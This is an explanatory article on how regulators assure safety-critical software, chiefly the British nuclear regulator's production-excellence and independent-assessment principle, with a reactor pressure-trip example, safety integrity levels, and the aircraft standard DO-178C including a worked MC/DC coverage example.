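# Assuring safety-critical computer systems: process standards, independent confidence-building and machine learning

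## What a regulator must be shown about a computer-based safety system

A safety-critical computer system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Such systems shut down nuclear reactors, fly aircraft and stop trains, and someone has to decide whether each one is reliable enough before it goes into service. Assurance means gathering evidence for that decision and arguing from it. Testing alone rarely provides enough evidence, because when the acceptable chance of failure is very low, engineers would need an impractical number of successful tests to justify the claim. Regulators therefore also ask how the supplier built the software, and what people independent of the supplier found when they examined and tested the finished product.

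The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, requires both kinds of evidence and has a name for each. Its inspectors work from ONR's guide NS-TAST-GD-046, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association also calls for both. The guide reproduces the association's requirement for best practice in making a computer-based protection system and for an assessment by experts independent of the system's designers and suppliers.

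### The pressure trip

Suppose a reactor's coolant pressure must stay below a set limit. Sensors measure the pressure, and a computer compares their readings with the limit many times a second. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the computer cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this a trip. The computer has no other function and does nothing visible for almost all of its working life.

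This computer is a safety system, which ONR defines as a system of high safety importance that acts in response to a fault or a potentially dangerous plant condition. The same reactor will have another computer that adjusts pumps and heaters to hold the pressure steady in normal operation. That computer is a safety-related system because it does an operational job that also makes the plant safer. ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023) illustrates the difference with two alarms. A "High" alarm, which is part of a safety-related system, sounds when the plant is drifting but still within its normal range, and the operator corrects the drift. A "High High" alarm sounds when the plant has left that range. By then a safety system is already acting, and the alarm only reports this.

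The label depends only on what a system does, not on how reliable it has to be, and either kind of system can fall into any of the three safety classes described below. The control computer still matters when there is a trip to back it up, because its failure may be the fault that drives the pressure up. ONR points out that the rate of demands on a safety system contributes directly to the frequency of accidents.

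The trip computer can fail in two ways. It can shut the reactor down for no reason, which is expensive and can itself start a fault sequence. Or it can do nothing while the pressure climbs past the limit. The second failure is the one that matters for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a safety system fails to act when the plant needs it. Each occasion on which the pressure passes the limit is a demand. Suppose demands arrive about once in ten years and the pfd is 1 in 10,000. Then

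0.1 demands per year × 0.0001 = 0.00001 unprotected demands per year,

or one in 100,000 years. For the control computer, which works all the time, a probability per demand makes little sense, and engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures per year instead.

### Who answers to whom

A supplier designs and makes the trip computer. The dutyholder, which on a licensed nuclear site is the licence holder, installs it and runs the plant. The regulator decides whether the dutyholder has made its case. ONR's draft revised *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) places prime responsibility for safety on the dutyholder, which cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have their own responsibilities, but a dutyholder cannot answer an inspector's question by saying that the supplier is satisfied. According to ONR's guidance *Safety cases*, the dutyholder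 needs enough technical capability to understand and act on safety work that others have produced.

The dutyholder must demonstrate that the system is safe, but the supplier holds much of the evidence. Static analysis, for instance, examines program code for faults without running it, so it requires access to the code. A dutyholder that buys an off-the-shelf device has to persuade the manufacturer to cooperate. Whatever the system's class, ONR expects the dutyholder to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code and to provide a justification if those efforts fail.

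The dutyholder sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which ONR defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. For the pressure trip, one claim might be that the computer will act on all but 1 in 10,000 demands. The argument would explain why the design, checks and tests justify that figure, and the evidence would be the records of all three. Condition 23 of the standard site licence requires an adequate safety case. The dutyholder also has a wider legal duty to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable.

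Inspectors assess the case using ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and the technical guides that support them. In most cases these are not law. A dutyholder may propose a different approach, and ONR tells inspectors to consider it on its merits, provided it delivers equivalent safety. Inspectors therefore rely partly on judgement to decide what they must be shown, and the guides exist largely to keep that judgement consistent.

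### Random and systematic failure

Engineers have long had good methods for estimating the reliability of hardware, but these methods mostly do not work for programs, for reasons the pressure trip illustrates.

Start with a relay in the trip circuit that sticks on 1 demand in 100. Fit a second relay, so that either can trip the reactor. The chance that both stick is

P(both stick) = P(first sticks) × P(second sticks, given that the first has).

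If the relays fail at random and independently, the second factor is also 1 in 100 and the product is 1 in 10,000, so adding one cheap duplicate relay makes the circuit a hundred times less likely to fail.

Now suppose the fault is in the program. The programmers assumed that a sudden jump in pressure meant a broken sensor, so they added a check that discards any reading far above the one before. When the pressure really does rise that fast, the program discards genuine readings and never trips. This is a systematic fault, a mistake in specification, design or code that is present from the start, rather than caused by wear, and leads to failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. If fast rises make up 1 demand in 100, one computer fails on 1 demand in 100. A second computer running the same program discards the same readings. The second factor in the formula is now close to 1, so the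 product stays at about 1 in 100 and the second computer adds almost no protection.

ONR states the point a little more cautiously, saying that simple duplication of software gives a limited improvement that is challenging to prove, since each copy may receive the same input values. Copies that sample the sensors at slightly different moments might occasionally behave differently, but no dutyholder could quantify this. The software counterpart of a duplicate relay is diversity, meaning a second system that achieves the same end by different means. It is also hard to show that two such systems fail independently.

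It may seem odd to speak of a program's probability of failure at all, since a program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs should do the same thing every time. The chance lies in the demands. Write p(d) for the probability that the next demand is of type d, and let f(d) be 1 if the program fails on that type and 0 if it does not. Then

pfd = sum over all d of p(d) × f(d).

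The pfd therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings. If the plant changes so that fast pressure rises become more common, an unchanged program becomes less reliable. An engineer cannot look up f(d) in a table, as one might look up the failure rate of a relay. Anyone who knew of a demand with f(d) = 1 would correct the program.

Hardware can also have systematic faults. In the draft principles, ONR lists design errors, manufacturing errors, maintenance errors, fires and floods among the causes that can make several duplicates fail at once, and concludes that common cause failure, not the number of duplicates, limits reliability. It is useful to distinguish simple equipment, which mostly fails at random, from complex designs, which can contain hidden mistakes. Microprocessors are complex enough to contain design mistakes. Inspectors also treat chips whose logic engineers write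 in a hardware description language just as they treat software, because the complexity is similar.

The dutyholder must analyse random hardware failures in the trip computer numerically. For the software, it must rely mainly on what ONR calls deterministic methods, such as compliance with standards and analysis of the code, supported by statistical testing where appropriate. IEC 61513, the general international standard for nuclear control systems, describes software reliability as "usually a qualitative measure".

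### Safety classes and integrity levels

Regulators still need a number to calculate accident frequency. They relate it to the software indirectly, starting with the safety function. The dutyholder places each function in category A, B or C, with A the most important, according to how often the initiating fault might occur and how bad the radiological consequences would be. The system then gets a safety class. In ONR's example scheme, class 1 covers any principal means of performing a category A function, so the pressure trip is class 1 if it is the principal means of a category A shutdown. Class 2 covers a significant contributor to a category A function or a principal means of performing a category B function, and class 3 covers any other contributor.

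IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four bands of required reliability called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. ONR links each class to a SIL and a range of failure probabilities as follows.

| Safety class | Range of pfd | Techniques ONR initially expects | Claim ONR initially accepts | Best claim ONR allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
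| 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The same figures apply, per year, to systems that work continuously. They are "high confidence" figures, meaning the dutyholder should be 95 to 99 per cent confident that the true value is no worse. The risk model of the whole plant normally uses best estimates at 50 per cent confidence, so the same computer can have two different figures without contradiction.

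The class 1 row covers both SIL 3 and SIL 4. ONR starts by expecting SIL 4 techniques for this class, even though it currently accepts no claim better than 1 in 10,000 for any single computer-based system. In the other rows, a dutyholder can move from the initial claim to the best one by meeting further requirements. To claim 1 in 1,000 for a class 2 system, for example, it must show that the hardware meets that figure and make a strong case for the software.

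For software, the SIL determines which methods to use. Since nobody can calculate the program's pfd from its parts, the required figure determines how rigorous the development and checking should be. ONR rightly describes the table as indicative guidance, because a team can apply every SIL 4 technique and still leave the jump check in the program. The methods make such a mistake less likely, but the table cannot show by how much.

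ONR warns inspectors about dutyholders combining modest claims for several safety-related systems, which some may do to avoid the demanding rows. Suppose the control computer, an alarm system and a display each receive credit for stopping 9 pressure faults in 10. Multiplying these claims would cut demands on the trip a thousandfold, from one in ten years to one in 10,000, and make the trip seem unimportant. But the multiplication assumes that the systems fail independently, and systematic faults undermine that assumption. Taken together, the safety-related systems in one fault sequence should receive credit of no better than about 1 in 10. If a dutyholder claims more, the inspector should consider treating them as safety systems.

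### Principle ESS.27

ESS.27 is the governing principle for computer-based safety systems. Where a system's reliability depends significantly on software, the dutyholder should show that appropriate standards and practices were followed throughout the software's development. ONR requires this demonstration to have two parts. Production excellence means showing that the work was of a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. Independent confidence-building means that people independent of the system's suppliers thoroughly assess whether the finished system is fit for purpose. ONR applies the procedure to any reliability claim better than about 3 in 10, which clearly includes claims of around 1 in 10.

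Evidence about a safety system can be divided into process evidence and product evidence. Process evidence concerns how people made the system, including the standards they followed, the reviews they held and the records they kept. An example is a record showing that a second engineer reviewed the pressure program. Product evidence comes from analysing the system's code or observing its behaviour, as in a test where the pressure rises quickly and the computer fails to trip.

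These two kinds do not correspond exactly to the two parts of ESS.27. Production excellence includes comprehensive testing of the product, and the independent team checks the supplier's design and production processes as well as the final code. The two parts differ chiefly in who does the work and when. If the supplier's engineers all believe that a sudden jump in pressure must be a sensor fault, they may well build the same assumption into their tests, and an outsider is more likely to question it.

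### The guidance in force in October 2026

ONR is rewriting its guidance, so the names above may soon change. When ONR (2025) announced its review of the Safety Assessment Principles, it planned to publish the new version in summer 2026. It published a draft on 27 July 2026 and closed the consultation on 18 September. *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version. In June 2026 ONR also replaced two older guides on safety cases with the new one used above. The announcement, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, covers only those two guides and does not change NS-TAST-GD-046.

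As of early October, the 2014 edition of the principles, which includes ESS.27, still applies. So does Issue 7 of the guide, which ONR published in December 2023 without technical changes from Issue 6. The guide is due for a major review in December 2026.

ONR (2026) proposes to replace ESS.27 with EDS.21, a principle on "programmable safety systems". In its consultation document, ONR describes the change as an update to modern terminology that covers programmable logic chips as well as conventional software. EDS.21 keeps both parts of ESS.27, now as a "good production approach" and an independent assessment of the production process and the resulting design, but it also omits the current text's strong recommendation of statistical testing and its call for measures that compensate for weaknesses in production. ONR says the rewrite aims to separate key expectations from detailed supporting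 guidance, so these two points may survive in the next issue of NS-TAST-GD-046.

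## Process standards and the demonstration of production excellence

A programmer who assumes that a sudden jump in pressure means a broken sensor can disable the pressure trip with a single line of code. Process standards are meant to keep such errors out of reactor software. They prescribe how developers specify, design, code, check and document software, and demonstrating production excellence largely means showing that the supplier followed them well. It is much less clear how a dutyholder can use that evidence to justify a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

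### The standards

IEC 61508 applies in any industry and has separate parts for general requirements, hardware and software. Nuclear power plants have their own standards. IEC 61513 sets general requirements for a complete control or protection system of any class. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, such as the reactor trip, and IEC 62138 covers software for categories B and C. IEC 61508 is the designated standard for other nuclear sites, such as chemical plants.

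The developers of the pressure trip therefore work mainly to IEC 61513 and IEC 60880. IEC 61508 also matters to them, because IEC 61513 does not explicitly link safety classes to SILs. ONR makes the link itself and consults IEC 61508's graded lists of techniques to judge how much rigour each class needs.

Compliance is not mandatory, but ONR tells inspectors that evidence of it greatly assists a dutyholder's case. The dutyholder states which standards it used, demonstrates conformance and justifies every departure. Regulators abroad take a similar view. Eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries set out their common position in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), first published in 2000. They expect developers of safety systems to meet every "shall" clause of IEC 60880, but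 accept that software may count as compliant if it meets the major part of a standard and the dutyholder shows that each departure is an acceptable alternative.

### The pressure trip from requirements to site

Engineers start from the plant safety analysis, which identifies the faults that could raise the pressure, and derive requirements that treat the computer as a black box. Some are functional, such as cutting the current to the magnets when the pressure passes the limit. Others concern accuracy, response time or reliability. The task force also wants engineers to document the valid range of every input and the criteria the software uses to accept or reject a reading. It notes that these criteria sometimes need to limit how fast the reading may change. ONR lists rate-of-change checks among the practices that coding standards should encourage.

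This type of check, which disables the trip, is good practice, but its limit was wrongly set below the fastest pressure rise that a real fault can produce. A programmer cannot see this mistake in the code, but a process engineer who knows how the pressure behaves in the worst fault can see it at once if shown the requirement.

For this reason the task force requires engineers to validate the requirements against the plant analysis, establishing that they are correct, complete, consistent and unambiguous. For a class 1 system, ONR also asks for animation where reasonably practicable, which means executing the specification as a simulation so that people can watch what it does. An animation fed with the fastest credible pressure rise would show the trip failing to act before anyone had written the program. Mathematical notation removes ambiguity from the requirements, but the people best placed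 to spot a wrong pressure limit may not be able to read it, and the task force accepts that developers must compromise between precision and readability.

In the design phase, developers divide the software into modules, each with a small, clear job and as little interaction with the others as possible. One module might read the sensors and another compare the readings with a limit. The program runs in a fixed sequence and generally avoids interrupts, which stop one piece of code to run another and make the order of events harder to predict. Designers also add defences against faults they have not found. If the program commands a valve to open, it checks after a set time that the valve has opened. A separate device called a watchdog forces a safe action, such as a trip, if the program stops sending it a regular signal.

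Many coding rules make a program harder to write but easier to check, and the task force says explicitly that legibility takes priority over ease of writing. It prohibits programs from requesting memory while running, because they may run out of it and an analyst cannot rule this out by examining the code. ONR wants every loop to have a declared maximum number of repetitions, which guarantees that it ends. Each variable should serve one purpose, nesting should go no deeper than four levels, and a choice between cases should cover every case and default to something safe.

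At every phase, checkers verify that the output meets what the previous phase required, so they can catch an error made by a programmer who misreads a correct design. They are much less likely to catch a mistake in the original requirements, because a faithful design and faithful code will reproduce it. For example, if the requirements document contains the wrong rate limit, every later phase can still pass verification.

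Testers must also show how much of the code their tests have run. Suppose the program checks for a jump in pressure and discards the reading if it finds one. A single test with a jump runs every line. Covering every branch takes a second test, without a jump, in which the program keeps the reading. Covering every path means testing every combination of successive decisions. Two tests may be enough to cover every branch of 20 independent yes-or-no decisions, but there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. None of this coverage will reveal that discarding the reading is a mistake if the tester, like the programmer, believes the computer should discard it.

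After integrating the hardware and software, the supplier validates the whole system. ONR defines validation as testing and evaluating the integrated computer for compliance with its functional, performance and interface requirements. The task force defines it as confirming that a product satisfies its intended use. A computer with the wrong rate limit could pass under ONR's definition, because it discards a fast pressure rise as specified. It would fail under the task force's definition if the tester checked whether it shuts down the reactor in every pressure fault.

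ONR wants validation tests to cover the full range of the specification, especially its boundaries, and to go slightly beyond them in case the system behaves dangerously there. Testers also read the code to devise tests for errors such as division by zero, and compare the results of calculations with values worked out beforehand.

All of this evidence applies to one version of the program, so the supplier uses configuration control to record which versions of the code, compiler and other tools went into the finished system. A new compiler can turn unchanged source code into different machine code, so the task force requires developers to retest the affected software unless they can show that the machine code is the same. ONR expects the plant to have arrangements that let staff load only a complete, approved program, and to check it for corruption before and after loading. Staff may need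 to adjust the trip limit, but they must keep it within the range that the safety case supports. Anyone who wants to change the program must first analyse the effect on its safety functions and then test the new version on equipment identical to that installed.

Testing continues on site, where ONR describes a cyclic test of all the hardware, typically lasting 400 hours, before plant commissioning begins. The full system then runs for an extended period before active commissioning, for example 12 months for a class 1 reactor safety system. Testers use real plant inputs as far as they reasonably can and justify any simulated ones. They will find loose connections and drifting sensors during a year of uneventful operation, but will learn little about the rate limit unless somebody simulates a fast pressure rise.

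### What a higher class adds

Much of this work applies to every system important to safety, but ONR expects more of it, and more independence from the people who do it, as the system's class and SIL rise.

| Activity | Class 3 (SIL 1) | Class 2 (SIL 2) | Class 1 (SIL 3 or 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant software standard | IEC 62138 | IEC 62138 | IEC 60880 |
| Who verifies and validates | Competent people who took no part in the activity | Competent people who took no part in the activity | An independent department, ideally with separate line management |
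| Code that tests must exercise | Every line and module call | Branches as well | Branches and paths as well |
| Static analysis, in ONR's example | Design review may be enough | Adds analysis of control flow and data flow | Adds boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors |
| Check of the machine code | No specific expectation | No specific expectation | Translation back into a form that checkers can compare with the specification |

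The table's last row concerns the compiler. Developers review source code, but the processor runs machine code, and a compiler or a malicious insider could introduce something that a source review would miss. Translating the machine code back is laborious, so it is reasonable to reserve it for the class in which an undetected fault matters most.

IEC 61508 similarly grades how strongly it recommends each technique at each SIL. Developers have to consider techniques such as defensive programming, modular design and formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and analyse a design. Few of these techniques are unique to SIL 4. A SIL 4 project mostly applies the same techniques as a SIL 2 project, but more extensively and thoroughly, and with less freedom to leave things out.

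### The three elements of production excellence

ESS.27 calls for a modern quality management system, a comprehensive testing programme and current technical design practice, which includes the design methods and coding rules above. Developers should have followed good practice as it stood when they built the system. ONR expects this work to avoid errors, to find and remove those that occur, and to tolerate those that remain undetected. A loop limit serves the first aim, a design review the second and a watchdog the third.

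Quality management provides evidence that people did the work. The supplier and dutyholder agree a plan covering everything from specification to maintenance, and the dutyholder arranges periodic independent audits against it. Without the resulting records, an inspector would have only the supplier's word that anyone had reviewed the pressure requirements.

The testing programme should check every function of the system. Before installation, people who had no part in specification or design verify each phase and validate the integrated system. After installation, the dutyholder demonstrates that the system works with the plant, using tests devised by people who did not specify, design or manufacture the system. The programme also includes dynamic testing, which runs the complete system to show that it functions as intended but need not produce a reliability figure. According to ONR, manufacturers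 do not generally carry out formal statistical testing as part of production excellence.

How much the three elements prove depends on what "excellence" means. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise the regulator, found the wording ambiguous. "Excellence" could refer to the process alone, so that a supplier who followed every procedure would meet the requirement. It could also cover the design, code and test plans that the process produced, since a process that produces poor work is hardly excellent. The broader reading is more sensible, because proof that the supplier held a design review on the right date is of little use to an inspector if the resulting design was bad.

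### Compensating activities

Few real projects follow every clause of a process standard. When an assessment finds a weakness in the production process, the dutyholder must carry out compensating activities, meaning extra work that addresses that weakness.

Suppose the trip uses an off-the-shelf smart pressure sensor, which contains a small computer. The task force requires the dutyholder to compare the manufacturer's production process with a suitable safety standard. The comparison shows that the manufacturer tested the sensor thoroughly but never measured which branches of the code the tests reached. A contractor adds instrumentation to the code, repeats the tests and finds that 30 of the 400 branches never ran. It then writes tests for those 30, investigates any failures and records the results. This gives the dutyholder the missing evidence, which a second audit of the manufacturer's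 quality system could not have supplied because it would not show how those branches behave.

Examining a device's software can take more work than its function suggests. According to the task force, one smart sensor that the nuclear industry analysed had 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for communicating with other equipment. If there were a gap in the manufacturer's process, the dutyholder could have to examine about six times as much communication code as sensing code.

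ONR expects the safety case to justify the choice of compensating activities and their effectiveness. It also forbids the dutyholder, in effect, from counting the same work as both a compensating activity and an independent confidence-building measure. If the contractor uses a static analysis tool to compensate for poor code reviews, the people carrying out the independent measures can still use static analysis, but should do it in a suitably different way, for example with another tool. They normally begin only after the compensating work has finished, so that they examine the system the plant will use.

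Some weaknesses are harder to repair. If nobody validated the trip's requirements, a process engineer can review them afterwards and may well find the wrong rate limit. But a late review cannot recover what the original team knew and chose not to write down. Task force members have also found that mistakes in requirements affect all later stages, when they can be difficult to correct. Compensation works best when a supplier did a discrete task badly or not at all, and someone can now do it properly on the finished product.

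### From a good process to a number

As Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, describe it, people show that software is fit for use primarily by appealing to standards, with supporting evidence such as test results. Most of these standards identify processes for each level of integrity. The aircraft software standard DO-178C also works with graded levels. Applied to the pressure trip, the reasoning runs as follows:

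1. The standard's techniques prevent faults or remove them.
2. This project applied the techniques properly.
3. A program with fewer faults fails dangerously less often.
4. The improvement is large enough to reach the target.

Therefore the trip fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.

The conclusion does not follow without the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. The target is an absolute figure, and the other premises show at most that the program is better than it would otherwise have been.

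Some rules prevent faults almost as a matter of logic. A program that never requests memory while running cannot fail because a request for memory was not met, and a loop with an enforced limit cannot run for ever. These rules eliminate a whole type of failure without anyone having to find an example of it.

Other techniques, such as reviews and comments in the code, depend on what people notice, and their benefit is plausible but harder to determine. ONR's advisers distinguish techniques that provide evidence about a system property, such as timing, from those that address defects in the code and relate only indirectly to the system's properties. They found a lack of theories or detailed arguments connecting the results of techniques to the properties that matter for the whole system.

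Experts do not always agree on the details. The task force says a program running at the base priority level should signal the watchdog, but ONR, a member of the task force, says in its own guide that a program at the highest level should. Both say the purpose is to detect programs stuck in a loop. The task force's version seems better if "base" means lowest, because a low-priority program runs only when the others have finished, so a missing signal reveals a program stuck at any level. A high-priority program might keep signalling while the lower-priority pressure calculation hung. A developer could comply with either document and still have a weaker watchdog than intended.

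The premise that the project applied the standards properly is the one inspectors can test most directly. They can read the audit reports, select a requirement and trace it through the design and code to a test. They can also ask who carried out a review and whether that person knew how pressurised reactors behave. The task force treats evidence of staff competence as a separate category, alongside evidence about the process and the product. This is wise, because one reviewer may use a checklist to examine the work thoroughly while another simply signs it.

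Records can show that a review happened and what it found, but a review that found nothing may mean that the design was good or that the reviewers were tired. Independent checks of the finished software provide a useful further test. If they find a significant number of faults, ONR takes this as a reason to doubt the production process as well as to correct the faults.

**Do fewer faults mean fewer dangerous failures?** Usually, but the number of faults is a poor guide to the pfd. What counts is how often demands trigger each one. Suppose the trip program contains ten small faults, each of which causes failure on a different 1 demand in 10 million, as well as the wrong rate limit, which causes failure on 1 demand in 100. The pfd is

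10 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001.

Reviewers who remove all ten small faults but miss the wrong rate limit have removed ten of the eleven faults, yet they have improved the pfd by only about one part in ten thousand. Removing the wrong rate limit alone would improve it ten-thousandfold. Process evidence tends to list completed activities and corrected faults, which does not show whether the fault that dominates the pfd was among those removed.

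This affects how a developer should apply a standard, because most of the detailed rules concern code, whereas the fault that defeats the pressure trip came from a belief about the plant. A project with immaculate code and a rushed requirements review could comply with many more clauses than one with a careful review and poorer code, yet be much less reliable.

The weakest premise is that the improvement is large enough. ONR suggests, for example, that a dutyholder might justify a claim of 1 failure in 100 by rigorously applying the full range of SIL 1 techniques and an appropriate selection of SIL 2 techniques. This is a sensible rule for an inspector, but nobody can calculate from it why adding the selected SIL 2 techniques justifies a claim ten times stronger than the ordinary SIL 1 claim.

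*What do we know about software reliability?*, a post on a system safety mailing list, explains that IEC 61508 deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failures. Instead, the standard gives a component a "systematic capability", which is not a numerical quantity. A component needs capability 3 to implement a SIL 3 function, and developers can claim a higher capability if they used more of the listed techniques. Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced integrity levels as an alternative to probabilities, at a time when engineers thought they could not treat software faults probabilistically. IEC 61508 later attached target failure rates to the same levels. A SIL therefore denotes both a target failure rate and a set of methods, which makes it easy to assume that using the methods achieves the rate.

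ONR partly allows for this uncertainty. For each class, it expects the techniques for a given SIL but initially accepts a claim at the least demanding end of that SIL's band. This caution seems right, although the size of the margin is a judgement.

### The evidence linking standards to failure rates

The obvious way to settle the matter would be to compare the failure rates of systems built to each SIL. In *Software Safety*, McDermid asks how far evidence can be found that risk varies with SIL, questions some of the assumptions behind the standards, and discusses the advantages of evidence about the product itself. McDermid (2014) later concludes, in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, that demonstrating a correlation between standards and accidents is infeasible.

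If 500 reactors each had a trip that failed once in 100,000 years, the industry would wait about 200 years for the first failure, and a comparison between SILs would need several failures at each level. Plants that share a program do not help much, because 500 copies of one program provide little evidence about other programs built to the same standard. Teams on SIL 4 projects also probably have more money and more experienced engineers than teams on SIL 1 projects, and they often build simpler systems. If their software failed less often, investigators would struggle to tell how much of the difference was due to the techniques.

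Less critical systems fail more often, so investigators could learn more from them. Investigators could also study a single technique, for instance by having two teams review the same specification by different methods and counting the faults each team finds. This would provide evidence on whether the technique removes faults, but not on how much any reduction in faults improves the pfd.

McDermid proposes instead to judge a standard by how much it reduces the uncertainty that every software project faces. Higher integrity levels should leave less uncertainty than lower ones. This replaces a question about rare accidents with one that people can ask about a project now, such as how sure anyone is that the rate limit exceeds the fastest possible pressure rise, and which activity made them sure. The proposal gives regulators a reasonable way to compare standards and to drop clauses that add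 paperwork without resolving doubt. But it does not yield a failure rate, and people can become more certain of something false.

### What can be said for the standards

The standards lack statistical support but draw on the experience of the engineers who write them, who have built and assessed many systems. The task force regards the standards as a record of expert knowledge and consensus, and warns that meeting them may not always be enough to ensure safety. The engineers' experience deserves weight, particularly where a rule has a clear mechanism behind it, but it is a weaker basis for numbers. ONR's advisers point out that the experts were in effect correlating the systems they had assessed with the techniques developers had used, and ask what evidence would be sufficient for such a judgement. The standards bodies have not explicitly validated their recommendations or maintained the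 rationale for them, so a reader often cannot tell whether a clause rests on experience or habit.

A second defence is that a standard can be good policy on average. ONR's advisers accept that recommendations may lead to better results over a population of systems, but add that evidence is still needed of what each system has achieved. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 in every 100 trip programs would contain a serious fault without a certain standard and 5 would with it. A regulator who believed these figures would be right to insist on the standard. But an inspector assessing one of the 100 has to judge whether that particular program contains a serious fault.

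On the same invented figures, if a serious fault is one that makes the pfd worse than 1 in 10,000, a dutyholder who knew only that its program came from this population could be 95 per cent confident that the program met the target. That is just enough for ONR, which asks for 95 to 99 per cent. Process evidence alone could therefore support the claim if someone knew what share of compliant programs miss the target, but that evidence is missing.

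The strongest defence of process standards is that testing the product cannot replace a sound process. According to the task force, it is widely accepted that assessors must do more than verify and test the finished code, because the quality of specification, design and coding has an important effect on the result. A program may be correct for one set of data and wrong for another, and testers try only some of the sets. They also need to know the right answer for each test, which they often take from the specification. If the specification is wrong, a program that follows it will still pass the test. A requirements review can find a wrong rate limit before anyone writes a test based on it, and a coding rule can exclude a fault that no practical number of tests would trigger.

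This argument makes process evidence necessary but not sufficient. The task force observes that compliance with rules or standards often fails by itself to demonstrate convincingly that a system is safe enough, which makes licensing slower and more expensive. It therefore requires the dutyholder to agree a plan with the regulator at the start of the project, stating which evidence about the process, the product and the staff will support the safety demonstration. The dutyholder must also state what compliance with each standard contributes to any specific claim. This is easy for a rule such as the loop limit, which supports a claim that the program will not hang in a loop. But for the claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, a dutyholder with only process evidence can do little more than cite the judgement of the experts who wrote the standard.

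## Certification that rests mainly on standards: aircraft and US reactors

Aircraft regulators also can't infer a software failure rate from a good development process, so they leave that rate out of their assessment. They set numerical targets for dangerous failures of the aircraft's systems and prescribe a demanding process for the software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on standards too, but it also asks what would happen to the plant if the software failed despite meeting them. Neither regime generally requires a team independent of the supplier to examine and test the finished software, as ONR does in Britain.

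### Software levels in DO-178C

Suppliers of airborne software work to DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to comply with the law, and its *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* gives closely matching European guidance. An objective is a result, such as source code that complies with the detailed design. DO-178C also describes activities that can achieve each objective and the evidence they should leave.

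Before any of this, safety engineers work out how a failure of each function would affect the aircraft. The worst effect sets the software level, as shown in this table. The table draws on figures from Rapita Systems, a vendor of software testing tools.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Target rate for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
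| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 or 8 |
| D | Minor | No demanding target | 26 | 2 or 5 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ by three at every level. Rapita Systems gives the higher counts, but the lower ones match the number marked for independence in the standard's own tables.

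Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. One is the coverage criterion explained below, and the other is a check on machine code that nobody can trace to the source code. The levels differ more in who does the checking. On the lower count, Level A requires independence for five quality assurance objectives and 25 verification objectives, including whether the requirements are accurate, whether the code complies with the design and whether the tests were adequate. Level C requires independence only for the five quality assurance objectives, so programmers may review their own code. Level D drops most checks on the detailed design and code.

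Independence in DO-178C means that someone other than the author verifies the work, and that person can be a close colleague. Quality assurance staff also need the authority to insist on corrections, but they too can work for the supplier.

The target rates in the table apply to the effect on the aircraft, and DO-178C expressly warns against reading them as failure rates for the software. Safety engineers may not enter a failure rate for Level A software in their calculations as they would for a pump. The reason is the same as for reactor software. As Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains, engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so the industry relies on a process meant to find and remove them.

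This is more candid than attaching a number to a set of techniques, but it leaves part of the target unproven. Roughly,

rate of catastrophic failure = rate from hardware + rate from design errors.

Engineers who show that the first term is below 1 in a billion, but assign no value to the second, have met the target only if the second term is negligible. They assume that it is, and their evidence is that the supplier met the objectives.

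### A worked example of MC/DC

Level A adds a coverage criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives certification staff a way to check a supplier's claim to have achieved MC/DC.

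Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to destroy lift. Under a simplified rule, they should deploy if the pilot has armed them (A) and the wheels either carry weight (B) or are spinning (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Should deploy? |
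|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Ordinary decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 2, which produce one "yes" and one "no" without changing C. The reduction in tests, compared with trying every combination, grows with the number of conditions. According to LDRA, another vendor of testing tools, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, so six conditions need at least 7 tests instead of 64.

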